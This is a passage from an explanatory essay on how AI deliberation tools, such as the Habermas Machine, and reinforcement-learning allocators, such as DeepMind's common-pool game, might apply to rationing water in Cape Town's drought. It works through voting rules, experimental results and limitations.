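The group members then rank the statements themselves, the same election rule picks a winner, and each member writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques to produce a new set of statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the winners of the two rounds. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

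Predicting votes saves a lot of reading, because four runs produce 64 drafts and the members see only four. But they may miss drafts that the second model wrongly predicted they would dislike.

### Five residents and three statements

Suppose five Cape Town residents write about how the city should cover its drought deficit, and the machine drafts three statements instead of 16:

- A: The city should charge by use, with much higher rates for heavy users.
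- B: The city should charge by property value, with a cap, and exempt poor households.
- C: Every household should pay the same monthly fee.

The table shows how strongly the second model expects each resident to agree with each statement, from 1 to 7. The scores are invented.

| Resident | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner living alone | 7 | 5 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Owner of a new rain tank | 7 | 5 | 3 | A, B, C |
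| Nurse who is rarely at home | 7 | 4 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Family of nine sharing one meter | 1 | 6 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Owner of a large guest house | 3 | 4 | 5 | C, B, A |
| **Average** | 5.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | |
| **Lowest** | 1 | 4 | 2 | |

The machine counts the votes with the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Three residents prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A beats B. A also beats C by three votes to two, and B beats C by four to one. The machine returns A because A beats both other statements.

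Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose nine residents vote, and four rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The Schulze method resolves this by also counting indirect wins, each of which is as strong as the smallest winning vote in its chain. A beats C through B, with votes of 7 and 6, so this win has a strength of 6. That is more than the 5 votes behind C's direct win over A. A's direct win over B, with 7 votes, is also stronger than B's indirect win over A through C, which has a strength of 5, so A wins the election.

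The Schulze method also keeps near-copies from splitting the vote, which matters because a single model writes all the drafts and many of them will be nearly the same.

### A rule for the worst-off

Statement A wins even though the family of nine would strongly object to it. Statement A also resembles the steeper tariff that Cape Town's council adopted in January 2018 in place of the levy.

A different rule could have protected the family. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that used the predicted scores themselves instead of rankings. It combined them with a formula that can give extra weight to the unhappiest members:

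W = [(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The scores of the n members are u₁ to uₙ, and α sets how heavily W penalizes a statement for pleasing some people much more than others. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, and A wins by 5.0 to 4.8. When α is 1, W becomes the nth root of the product of the scores, and B wins by 4.7 to 4.0. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts, and B wins by 4 to 1. Economists call this last version Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging an arrangement by how it treats the person it leaves worst off.

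The choice of rule has mattered less in practice than this example suggests. When Bakker and colleagues compared the rules on real groups, they found no reliable difference in either the average agreement or the lowest. Perhaps the drafts were already compromises, so the same ones did well under every rule. The three statements in the example are rival policies, and a council choosing among such policies would have more reason to worry about the rule.

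The team later replaced scores with rankings. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that one person's strength of feeling is hard to weigh against another's, and that scores reward people who exaggerate. If the guest house owner wrote so angrily that the model predicted a score of 1 for statement A instead of 3, A's average would fall to 4.6 and B would win. Under the Schulze method, which uses only rankings, the anger would not change the result because the owner already ranked A last. But rankings don't show the difference between the owner, who mildly dislikes A, and the family, who may not be able to pay.

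*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a method that aims to serve the least satisfied person as it writes the statement, instead of choosing among finished drafts. The paper measures success by how likely an LLM would be to write the statement after reading that person's opinion, which is a very indirect substitute for asking the person.

### What the experiments found

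The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. Most had signed up through an online research platform, and the researchers paid them more than the living wage.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the team formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The researchers gave these mediators some training and promised them a bonus for each statement the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The machine did modestly better than these amateurs, but the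 experiment did not test it against professional mediators.

The critiques helped. People preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might have liked it only because it came later and they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which a machine that hadn't seen the critiques wrote some of the revised statements. People preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

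Groups also ended up less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group that splits three to two scores 20 points, four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups that read and rated each other's opinions without mediation showed no change.

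People's views converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the convergence may come from a good statement written after hearing each side separately, rather than from the AI itself. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. The first statements gave their views a matching weight of 0.29, and the statements revised after critiques gave them more than their share, at 0.36. People's own views still drifted toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. The researchers found no sign that groups moved because the statements leaned one way, but this finding does not cover deliberate attempts to steer a group.

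The team then repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. The groups again became less divided. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of most real citizens' assemblies, the participants did not hear from experts before they deliberated.

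### From five people to a thousand

Five people could settle most disagreements by talking among themselves, so the Habermas Machine will matter for a city only if it works with far more people. Modern LLMs can process thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper warns that a statement written to please that many people could be short and bland, and that it would be hard to check whether the model had based it on made-up opinions.

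The paper's most promising answer is to merge positions in stages. A thousand residents would be split into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would draft a common position for each table. It would then combine the tables into ten larger groups, treating each table as one member, and finally merge the ten groups' positions into one. Residents could check their own table's statement and trace it through each later stage. Nobody has yet shown that this works with real groups.

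If the method were applied to Cape Town's 61,002 commenters, it would need five rounds and produce 6,782 statements. Officials could not read that many closely, but a resident would need to read only five to see what happened to a point as it moved up through the rounds.

The result would depend heavily on how residents were seated. Suppose 200 of the thousand residents live in very large households and object to charging by use. If the organisers spread them evenly, there will be two at every table, and if the tables' statements leave out their objection, no later merge can restore it. If they sit together, they will fill 20 tables, and 20 statements will carry their objection into the next round. Random seating is therefore risky for small groups with a particular need, even though it sounds neutral. A city could run the merge both ways and publish any point that appears in only one of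 the results.

The process can be unfair in other ways too. The 2026 paper points out that people may not like any of the drafts, however fair the election between them. The model's predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages, and Cape Town's residents write in isiXhosa and Afrikaans as well as English. If the nurse in the example above wrote in isiXhosa and the model misread the opinion as favouring B over A, B would beat A by three votes to two, changing the winner. The paper suggests showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct mistakes, asking them questions when the model is unsure, and using other AI systems to look for flaws in the statements.

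The team's trained ranking model did better than a much larger LLM without that training, which suggests that a city would need examples from its own residents. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so a current LLM might need fewer examples.

### What would be different in a drought

The British volunteers could give way on a question like the voting age without losing anything. The guest house owner, however, stands to lose money under statement A and so has a reason to misstate both facts and opinions. The 2026 paper leaves open whether people would still take part in good faith when the result affects them. They might, because people with a lot to lose also have more reason to take the exercise seriously.

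Facts also matter more in a drought. The Habermas Machine doesn't check them, so it can repeat its users' false beliefs. If four out of five people in a group think that informal settlements are draining the dams, the group's statement may well include that claim, although those settlements used about 4 percent of the city's water. The error would then look more credible because it would appear as the group's agreed view. A city could reduce this risk by first giving everyone the same short briefing on dam levels and water use by type of household, much as citizens' assemblies do with expert evidence.

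Even a fair and accurate statement doesn't make anyone use less water. Users of the Habermas Machine never meet, so they can't exchange the promises that mattered in Ostrom's laboratory games. They may speak more freely because the other participants can't judge them. But the 2026 paper acknowledges that the method does little to build trust between participants, and that without trust, a policy people support in principle may fail in practice. The method would suit a decision the council can carry out alone, such as a tariff, better than one that depends on four million people using less water at home.

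Bakker and colleagues tested what happens when people's opinions are missing by quietly leaving some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members agreed with the result less than the others did, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. This shows that the statements reflect what people wrote, which is reassuring, but it also suggests that they may represent people less well if they don't comment. That is a concern for Cape Town, where fewer than 9 percent of households can have commented on the drought charge. Using an AI mediator might also reduce the number who take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

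A mediator may also need context that participants take for granted. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) reports on interviews with 14 Wikipedia editors, who found that AI summaries of their disputes often missed points that mattered to their community. Someone in Manenberg who complains about "the device" means the one that cuts off the household's water each day, and a model without that context could classify the comment as a complaint about faulty equipment.

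Some critics reject the machine's aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the values that DeepMind built into its design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) sets out a related objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus, and that searching for the most agreeable wording may conflict with people reasoning freely together. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it describes the dispute fairly. This might be the most useful kind of statement in a drought, because a council that reads "we agree that heavy users should pay more, but disagree on whether to measure heavy use per household or per person" knows what it still has to decide.

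### Sending an AI representative instead

People using the Habermas Machine still have to write, read, rank and criticise, and many won't have the time. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, tried handing that work to AI as well. On their public website, an AI agent interviews each user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then joins discussions on its own, writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed statements and sometimes drafts one. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from the rankings. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the result updates when they do. At the time of the paper, the site had 159 agents and had hosted 140 discussions.

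A city could put a new question to such agents every week of a drought, without asking residents to fill in another form. But the agents sounded alike. Low and colleagues rated the similarity of opinions within a discussion on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes were no more distinctive.

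Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, this flaw would be dangerous in a drought, because a council might see thousands of households apparently agreeing when the agreement mostly reflected one model's tendencies. Interviewing people about the specific question seems to be the remedy, but it would use up some of the time saved.

Users rarely caught mistakes. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one, even though the site emailed them weekly to ask them to review what their agent had done. Correcting an opinion didn't change what the agent had already written in similar discussions. A household that had taken in three relatives might correct one opinion and still be misrepresented in several others.

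Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement and concluded that statements most people recognise as their own tend to be vague. Two AI judges scored how ready each statement was to put into practice, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The site's own method got 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Telling an LLM to read the opinions and be specific got 3.9 and 2.9 from the same judges. But the judges disagreed about how well the specific statements represented people. One thought they were a better match than a plain LLM summary for 26 percent of the agents, and the other thought so for 87 percent. The conclusion is still plausible, since most Capetonians could have endorsed "everyone should save their fair share", but the city had to announce a number of litres.

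### Governments that have used AI to consult the public

Governments have begun to use simpler AI tools on real decisions, including one about water. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses to a public consultation held between February and April 2025. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, an AI tool called Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts checked the results in 22 hours. At the same rate, sorting Cape Town's 61,002 comments would have cost less than £300, and experts could have checked the results in the four days before the council met.

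The government says that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human reviewers almost 83 percent of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55 percent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match while each group had only one. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which is higher when more of the right themes are found and lower when wrong ones are added. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. So Consult was about as consistent as people, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

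The commission also considered surveys by two campaigns, and its *Interim summary of responses* names the organisations that ran them. Cape Town could have done the same with the roughly 55,000 comments from one petition site. But the commission's process was sorting rather than mediation, because officials and experts decided what Consult's themes meant without a round of critiques from the people who had written in.

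Other projects let people respond to each other. In July 2025 Washington, DC, launched a site called deliberation.io with a question about how much the city should support AI innovation. According to StateScoop, residents comment anonymously, vote on other people's comments and answer follow-up questions that prompt them to refine their views. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which helped develop the platform, says partners in Ghana have used it too.

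The closest case to a water crisis is Engaged California, a state programme that first asked people how to rebuild after the Los Angeles fires of 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists it among the projects where LLMs can condense thousands of contributions into a map of themes without losing minority positions. But the emergency was over by then, and participants were deciding what to build next rather than having to give up water within weeks.

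The London borough of Camden tried to combine large numbers of participants with real discussion. It asked residents what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care, and more than 1,200 answered. The organisers then drew 41 of them at random, to reflect the borough's population, for three online sessions, and took the group's ideas back to everyone else before a final round. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that ran the trial with the council, reports that some discussions had no human facilitator, only software that nudged people who hadn't spoken. Between 83 and 93 percent of participants felt able to share their views in these sessions. But there were long silences, and one participant noticed two others who hardly spoke and seemed nervous. Participants also got to know each other better when they could see each other's faces.

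A randomly selected group like Camden's would have helped with Cape Town's biggest gap, the households that never commented, but it would have been too slow. Camden Council's project took nearly six months, from 22 September 2025 to 11 March 2026, and Cape Town had only four months between its disaster plan and the 50-litre limit. A city could instead hold the discussion in a wet year, asking residents what they would give up at each restriction level and who should be exempt. When dam levels fell, the city would only need to ask what had changed.

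## An AI that allocates a shared pool among players

Google DeepMind has also tested an AI that decides how much each person gets from a shared pool. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained it to divide the pool among four people over repeated rounds so that they would keep refilling it. The players had to accept the AI's allocations, so it is an allocation tool rather than a mediator like the Habermas Machine, which drafts a policy that people can accept or reject.

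### The game

The pool is a field that starts with 200 flowers. Each round, a "manager" divides the flowers among the four players, who each decide how many to keep and how many to return. The returned flowers multiply by 1.4 before the next round. The field holds at most 200, and if it falls to zero it never recovers. In the first three experiments, a game lasted up to 40 rounds. Players didn't know how many rounds there would be, and the researchers paid them only for the flowers they had kept up to a randomly chosen round, so nobody could profit by waiting until the last round and keeping everything.

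Suppose the manager hands out the full field, 50 flowers to each player. If everybody returns about 36, the field grows back to 200, and each player can keep about 14 flowers per round, or about 570 over 40 rounds. If everybody keeps all 50, the game ends. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows a round in which two players returned nothing, one returned 14 flowers and one returned 28. Those 42 flowers grew to 58.8, so the field lost more than two-thirds of its flowers.

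The researchers first tried managers that followed a fixed formula:

e = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c/C

Here e is what a player receives, R is the number of flowers in the field, c is what that player returned in the last round, and C is the total all four returned. The weight w sets the mix between equal shares (w = 1) and shares proportional to what each player returned (w = 0). The table applies the formula to the 58.8 flowers left after the bad round.

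| Player | Returned | Equal shares (w = 1) | Half and half (w = 0.5) | Proportional shares (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | 14.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |

The weight also determines whether it pays to return a flower. As long as the field is below 200, each extra flower that a player returns brings that player this many flowers in the next round:

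0.35w + 1.4(1 − w)

With equal shares, the player gets back only 0.35, because three-quarters of the benefit goes to the others. With proportional shares, the player gets back 1.4, because each player receives their own contribution plus 40 percent. The half-and-half mixture returns 0.875, slightly less than the flower was worth.

Proportional shares therefore give people a good reason to return flowers, but a player who returns nothing even once cannot recover. That player will receive nothing in the next round, and so will have nothing to return in the round after that. An offer of less than one flower has the same effect, because players can return only whole flowers. Once the field is full, one player's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

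### Training on imitations of people

The AI allocator learned by reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to maximise a score. The score was the total number of flowers that the four players kept over the whole game. RL needs far more games than people could reasonably play, so the researchers worked in four steps:

1. They recorded 537 games in which people played under various managers, including an early version of the AI.
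2. They trained neural networks to imitate these people, by predicting how much a player would return given the latest offers, everybody's last returns and the size of the field.
3. They had the allocator manage games among the virtual players, and adjusted it 500,000 times to raise the total.
4. They tested the result on new people.

An earlier study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), showed why the imitations matter. Four players, one of whom often had a higher income than the others, contributed to a common fund that an AI redistributed. The researchers trained one version of the AI on imitations of people and another on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When incomes were unequal, the second version gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left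 less for everyone. Players who tried both versions preferred the one trained on imitations of people by 57 percent to 43.

### What happened with real players

The first experiment with the flower game had 160 groups of four, 40 for each kind of manager. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything.

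| Manager | Gini coefficient of what players kept | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that ended with all four still receiving flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | about 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Half and half | about 0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional shares | just under 0.4 | 60% | none |
| AI allocator | just over 0.2 | 65% | 36% or 55% |

Equal shares usually led to a quick collapse, and the Gini coefficient was low only because everyone ended up with little. Proportional shares kept more games going, but always excluded at least one player and sometimes left only one. Under the AI allocator, players kept about 150 percent more than under proportional shares, the best of the fixed formulas, and divided it more equally, even though the allocator's score did not include equality.

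The last figure in the table is uncertain. Koster and colleagues write that 65 percent of the AI's games lasted and that 55 percent "of these" ended with all four players. Taken literally, that means 36 percent of all games ended with all four, only slightly better than the half-and-half mixture. But the 55 percent may refer to all 40 games, since 55 percent of 40 is exactly 22, while 55 percent of the 26 games that lasted is not a whole number. The AI's advantage in earnings is much clearer than its advantage in keeping everyone in the game.

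The AI allocator punished people who kept too much, typically by giving them nothing for one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which let them start returning flowers again. It was harsher when the field was low and shared more equally when the field was nearly full. To check this, the researchers gave the allocator false information about the size of the field in games with virtual players, and its offers changed accordingly. Its offers also tended to come before a player's returns, which suggests that they encouraged people to cooperate as well as rewarding those who already had.

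In a later experiment, groups played three games in a row, either under a retrained version of the AI or under proportional shares. The researchers told the proportional groups that they could sustain the field if everyone kept 29 percent of each offer. Those groups still kept less in the third game than in the first, while the groups under the AI kept more. Similarly, in Ostrom's laboratory, announcing the best joint strategy changed people's behaviour for only one round.

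The players could not talk to each other, although talking had helped Ostrom's groups most. Koster and colleagues prevented it because they wanted to know what an allocator could achieve when people have no way to organise themselves. They therefore didn't compare the AI with conversation, and four people who could talk might have done as well without the AI.

### A rule simple enough to explain

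The AI's policy was hard to describe, because it depended on the history of each game. So the researchers tried to capture its main features in the original formula by letting w depend on how full the field was:

w = (R/200)^k

They tried values of k from almost 0 to about 150 on the virtual players, and earnings were highest at 22. With an exponent this high, shares stay almost entirely proportional until the field is nearly full.

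| Flowers in the field | w | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 195 | 0.57 | 27.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

Suppose the field is full and three players each return their 36 flowers, but the fourth keeps all 50. The field falls to about 150, and the fourth player's next offer is less than a tenth of a flower. The other three share nearly all of the 150 and can keep the field at that level indefinitely without the fourth. If they each return about 45 flowers instead of 36 for one round, the field rises to 190 and the fourth player gets 15. Under lower exponents, players who had dropped out got back in sooner, but their offers were too small for them to take part properly.

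In the second experiment, players under this rule kept about as much as players under the AI, and the amounts were more equal. The researchers then retrained the AI on 990 games, including games managed by its earlier version and by the simple rule. In the third experiment, with 80 groups for each manager, players under the retrained AI earned slightly more than players under the rule, but their earnings were again less equal.

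The players rated the rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute, and they were keener to play under it again.

### What the players agreed to

This preference is weaker evidence than it seems that players favored the rule because it was explained to them. Each player experienced and rated only one of the two managers. The rule was also more equal, which could have made it seem fairer even to players who didn't understand it. The researchers also deliberately described the managers differently, telling players under the rule how it worked but telling players under the AI only that the manager was trying to help everyone make as much money as possible. To separate these causes, they would have needed to give some groups the clear description and others the vague one under the same manager.

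Even the clear description left out how full the field had to be before the manager gave flowers to everyone. It stated only that the manager would tend to do so when the field had a lot of flowers, no matter how little each player had returned. Most people would probably call a field with 150 flowers out of 200 fairly full, but under the rule a player who had returned nothing would get almost none of them. Players understood the general idea but couldn't have predicted their own share. A city using such a rule would have to publish the point at which sharing changes, much as Cape Town published the limit for each restriction level.

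The 2022 study is a better test of consent. Players tried two ways of redistributing the fund, then voted on which to use in a final set of paid rounds. The more votes a method got, the more likely it was to be used. The AI's method won 66 percent of the votes against equal shares, 61 percent against returns proportional to contributions, and 54.5 percent against returns based on the share of income each player contributed. It also won 62 percent against people the researchers had trained for about an hour to redistribute the fund. But when the richest player had five times the income of the others, the AI's method did no better than returns based on the share of income contributed.

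Koster and colleagues didn't explain any of these methods to the players, so people can come to prefer a method just by experiencing it. But they have to try the alternatives first, and a city can't put its residents through two kinds of rationing in the middle of a drought. Before a drought, the city could have a random sample of residents try both methods in a game, with the rules explained, and publish how they voted.

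The players in the 2022 study also didn't know that an AI had designed one of the methods. The researchers leave open whether people would trust such a method if they knew, and say their results don't support "AI government". *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) argues that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent and interpretable, and that the outputs of large neural networks are often neither. On that view, the slightly higher earnings of the retrained AI would be a poor reason to choose it over the rule. A household that loses water under a published rule can check the calculation and point out a mistake, which it couldn't do if the decision came from a neural network.

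### How a drought differs from the game

In the game, the players fill the pool, so if it is low, somebody must have kept too much, and it makes sense for the allocator to become stricter. But Cape Town's dams depend on rain, and they can be low even when everyone has saved as much as the city asked. A rule that becomes stricter as the pool shrinks would then punish people for low rainfall.

Saved water doesn't grow, either, and a little of it evaporates from the dam. Even under fully proportional shares, a household that gave up a litre in January could get back no more than a litre in April. That might still be worthwhile if the taps could run dry in April, but the household would get none of the 40 percent growth that rewarded cooperation in the game. The game would fit a farmers' irrigation canal better, because the work farmers put into clearing and repairing it increases the water they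 all receive. It would also fit a fund for repairing leaks, if each rand spent saved more than a rand's worth of water.

The AI's main punishment was to give people nothing. Nobody may do that with drinking water, to which South Africans have a constitutional right. A city could get round this by setting aside a basic amount for every person and applying the rule only to what remains:

Household's water = b × n + s × (R − b × N)

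Here b is the basic amount per person, n is the number of people in the household, N is the number of people in the city, R is the water available each day, and s is the household's share under the rule. At 50 litres per person a day, the basic amount for all of Cape Town comes to 200 MLD. If households have 600 MLD to share, a third is divided equally per person. If they have 250 MLD, 80 percent is divided this way, and at 200 MLD all of it is, which leaves nothing to allocate by the rule.

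This would also deal with another mismatch. Koster and colleagues' rule becomes less equal as the pool shrinks, whereas rationing in a drought usually becomes more equal, as it did under Cape Town's shrinking limits per person. In Cape Town, the simple rule would have set w at 0.51 in November 2014, when the dams were 97 percent full. A year later, with the dams at 71 percent, w would have been 0.0005, and almost all the water would have gone to households in proportion to what they had contributed.

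It isn't obvious what should count as a contribution. The natural choice is the amount of water a household saves, but this can favour richer households. According to Abajian and colleagues' figures, the richest tenth of households cut their use of city water by about 22 kilolitres a month, and the poorest tenth by about 4. If the city had shared out water in proportion to litres saved, each of the richest households would have received more than five times as much as each of the poorest, partly as a reward for having had a large garden and drilled a borehole. Measuring savings as a share of earlier use, in the spirit of the 2022 study, would reduce the gap to about two and a half times, but would still reward people for having wasted water before the drought.

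The virtual players would also be much harder to build, because Cape Town has had only one Day Zero campaign to learn from. Koster and colleagues could record hundreds of games under many different managers, and their virtual players then correctly predicted how people would behave under a rule that was not used in those games. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that virtual players can miss sudden shifts in a whole group's behavior, such as the jump in telephone use once enough people had bought one. The rush to drill boreholes was arguably such a shift, and old water bills showed no sign of it.

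Koster and colleagues tested only people in the UK and the US, and they don't assume that their findings would hold in more natural settings. Tacchetti and colleagues say that AI-designed policies are not ready for real use, especially for sensitive matters such as redistribution or public health, and rationing water involves both.

The brief, reversible penalty may be the most useful idea to borrow, because it depends least on how the pool refills. Cape Town restricted the flow to homes that used too much water. A city doing the same could limit a home to its basic amount for a fixed number of days, restore the normal supply automatically, and restrict it again only if heavy use returned. This wouldn't require AI, and the city would still have to check first whether the cause was a leak or a large household.

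### Many small pools instead of one

A real water system is rarely a single pool. The unconnected dams of the Groenland and Villiersdorp growers are one example. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extends the work of Koster and colleagues to networks of overlapping local pools, using computer simulations with no human players.

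Their networks have 50 simulated people, each at the centre of a pool shared with that person's neighbours. Somebody with four neighbours belongs to five pools and needs at least 5 units of the resource to contribute to them. Below that, the person can't contribute at all, which Oin and colleagues call a poverty trap. Contributions grow by 50 percent, up to a limit, and a planner divides each pool among its members. People don't reason about what to do. Each of them picks a random neighbour and copies that neighbour's behaviour with probability

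P = 1 / (1 + exp(own payoff − neighbour's payoff))

A player has a 50 percent chance of copying a neighbour who has earned the same amount, and an 88 percent chance if the neighbour has earned 2 units more.

Contributions collapsed under equal shares here as well. Under proportional shares, only about half the people kept contributing, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.65. On networks with a few very well-connected people, a planner trained by reinforcement learning got nearly everyone to contribute, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

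Without guidance, the planner did not learn this in any of the eight training runs. It succeeded in seven out of eight when it began by imitating three simple rules, including a version of the one that Koster and colleagues had derived from their own AI. When it had only equal and proportional shares to imitate, it failed every time.

Oin and colleagues then reduced the trained planner to a simple rule. The rule mixes equal shares, proportional shares and a share reserved for the person at the centre of the pool, with weights that depend on how many neighbours that person has and how much the group owns. People with few neighbours sometimes keep a large share of their own pool, those with a moderate number receive shares mostly in proportion to what they contribute, and the best-connected people share more equally when their group is well off. On new networks and over much longer periods,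 this rule kept working while the original planner became unstable. Even a city that cared only about results would have reason to prefer such a rule, because the next drought will differ from those in the training data.

In networks where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the planner weighted equal sharing most heavily in the poorest groups, at 0.40, compared with 0.04 in the next poorest. This is the opposite of Koster and colleagues' rule, which drops equal sharing when the pool is low, and much closer to how cities ration water in a drought. It makes sense in this model because a person who falls below the minimum can no longer contribute.

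The finding is tentative, though, because one of the two rules depends on the size of the pool and the other on how much its members own. The simplified weights also fit the planner's behaviour worst in the poorest groups. In networks where some people had many more neighbours than others, the weight on equal shares in those groups was only 0.06 to 0.13.

### A test on a real river

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) tests RL on a model of the Nile, in which the shared water comes from rain rather than from players' contributions. Each month for 20 simulated years, the software sets how much water to release from four dams in Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt. It has four conflicting goals: limit irrigation shortages in Egypt, limit them in Sudan, keep the water behind Egypt's High Aswan Dam high enough to generate power, and produce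 electricity at Ethiopia's new dam.

The software produces a set of plans that each do better on some goals and worse on others, rather than choosing between these goals. The researchers score the set by how wide a range of results it can match or beat. With only two goals, a plan that scores 0.8 for Egypt and 0.5 for Ethiopia covers an area of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Adding a plan that scores 0.5 for Egypt and 0.8 for Ethiopia raises the area to 0.55, because the set now includes a plan that is better for Ethiopia.

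The best of three reinforcement learning (RL) methods reached 68 percent of the score of a specialised method that water engineers already use, and the other two did far worse. The specialised method also found 327 plans on average, compared with 41 for the best RL method. It may have had the advantage of more simulated time, because it ran 20,000 trials, probably of 20 years each, while the RL methods trained on 200,000 simulated months in total. Newer RL methods may do better. Still, a city planning dam releases has no strong reason to replace its existing software with RL.

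A set of plans is more useful to a mediator than a single allocation because the parties can see what each would gain or lose under every plan. But Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia would still have to agree on one of the 327 plans, which is the hardest part.

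## AI mediators in disputes and simulated water talks

Researchers have started to test LLMs as mediators. Their experiments with people involve small private disputes, and those about rivers and drought mostly use AI agents in place of people.

### A dispute over a basketball jersey

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with human ones in an online role-play. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and who apologises.

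The sellers were 164 people recruited online. An LLM always played the buyer, so that the disputes would be angry enough to need a mediator. An AI mediated for 55 of the sellers, an untrained person mediated for 50, and the other 59 had no mediator. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues by importance, and could earn up to $3 extra for a deal that matched those priorities. The mediators could see both sides' point allocations. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away. If either walked away, the seller got no bonus.

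With the AI mediator, 47 percent of disputes ended in a walkout, compared with 54 percent without a mediator and 58 percent with a human one. In groups this small, those differences could easily be due to chance.

The AI did seem to calm people down. Another LLM rated the emotion in the seller's messages from 0 to 1, just before and just after each intervention. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI's messages. It didn't change reliably after the human mediators' messages, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in.

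The fall is small, and the measure is not very reliable. The LLM's ratings of anger correlated moderately with those of human raters (0.58), but its ratings of fear hardly correlated with theirs (0.03). Yet fear and anger contributed most to the AI's advantage. For anger alone, the difference between the three groups just missed statistical significance.

### Finding something to trade

A mediator can do more than keep people calm if the two sides care most about different things. Suppose a city wants farmers to release water from their dams, and the farmers want the city to promise compensation if the next winter is dry. Each side divides 100 points between the two issues to show how much each matters to it. The city puts 80 points on getting the water and 20 on avoiding the promise, while the farmers put 20 on keeping the water and 80 on getting the promise.

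| Deal | City's points | Farmers' points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water, no compensation | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Half the water, half the compensation | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All the water, full compensation | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Splitting each issue down the middle looks fair, but both sides do better if each gives way on the issue it cares less about. Integrative potential measures how much room there is for such trades. Hale and Gratch calculate it from the two sides' points, which for two issues gives

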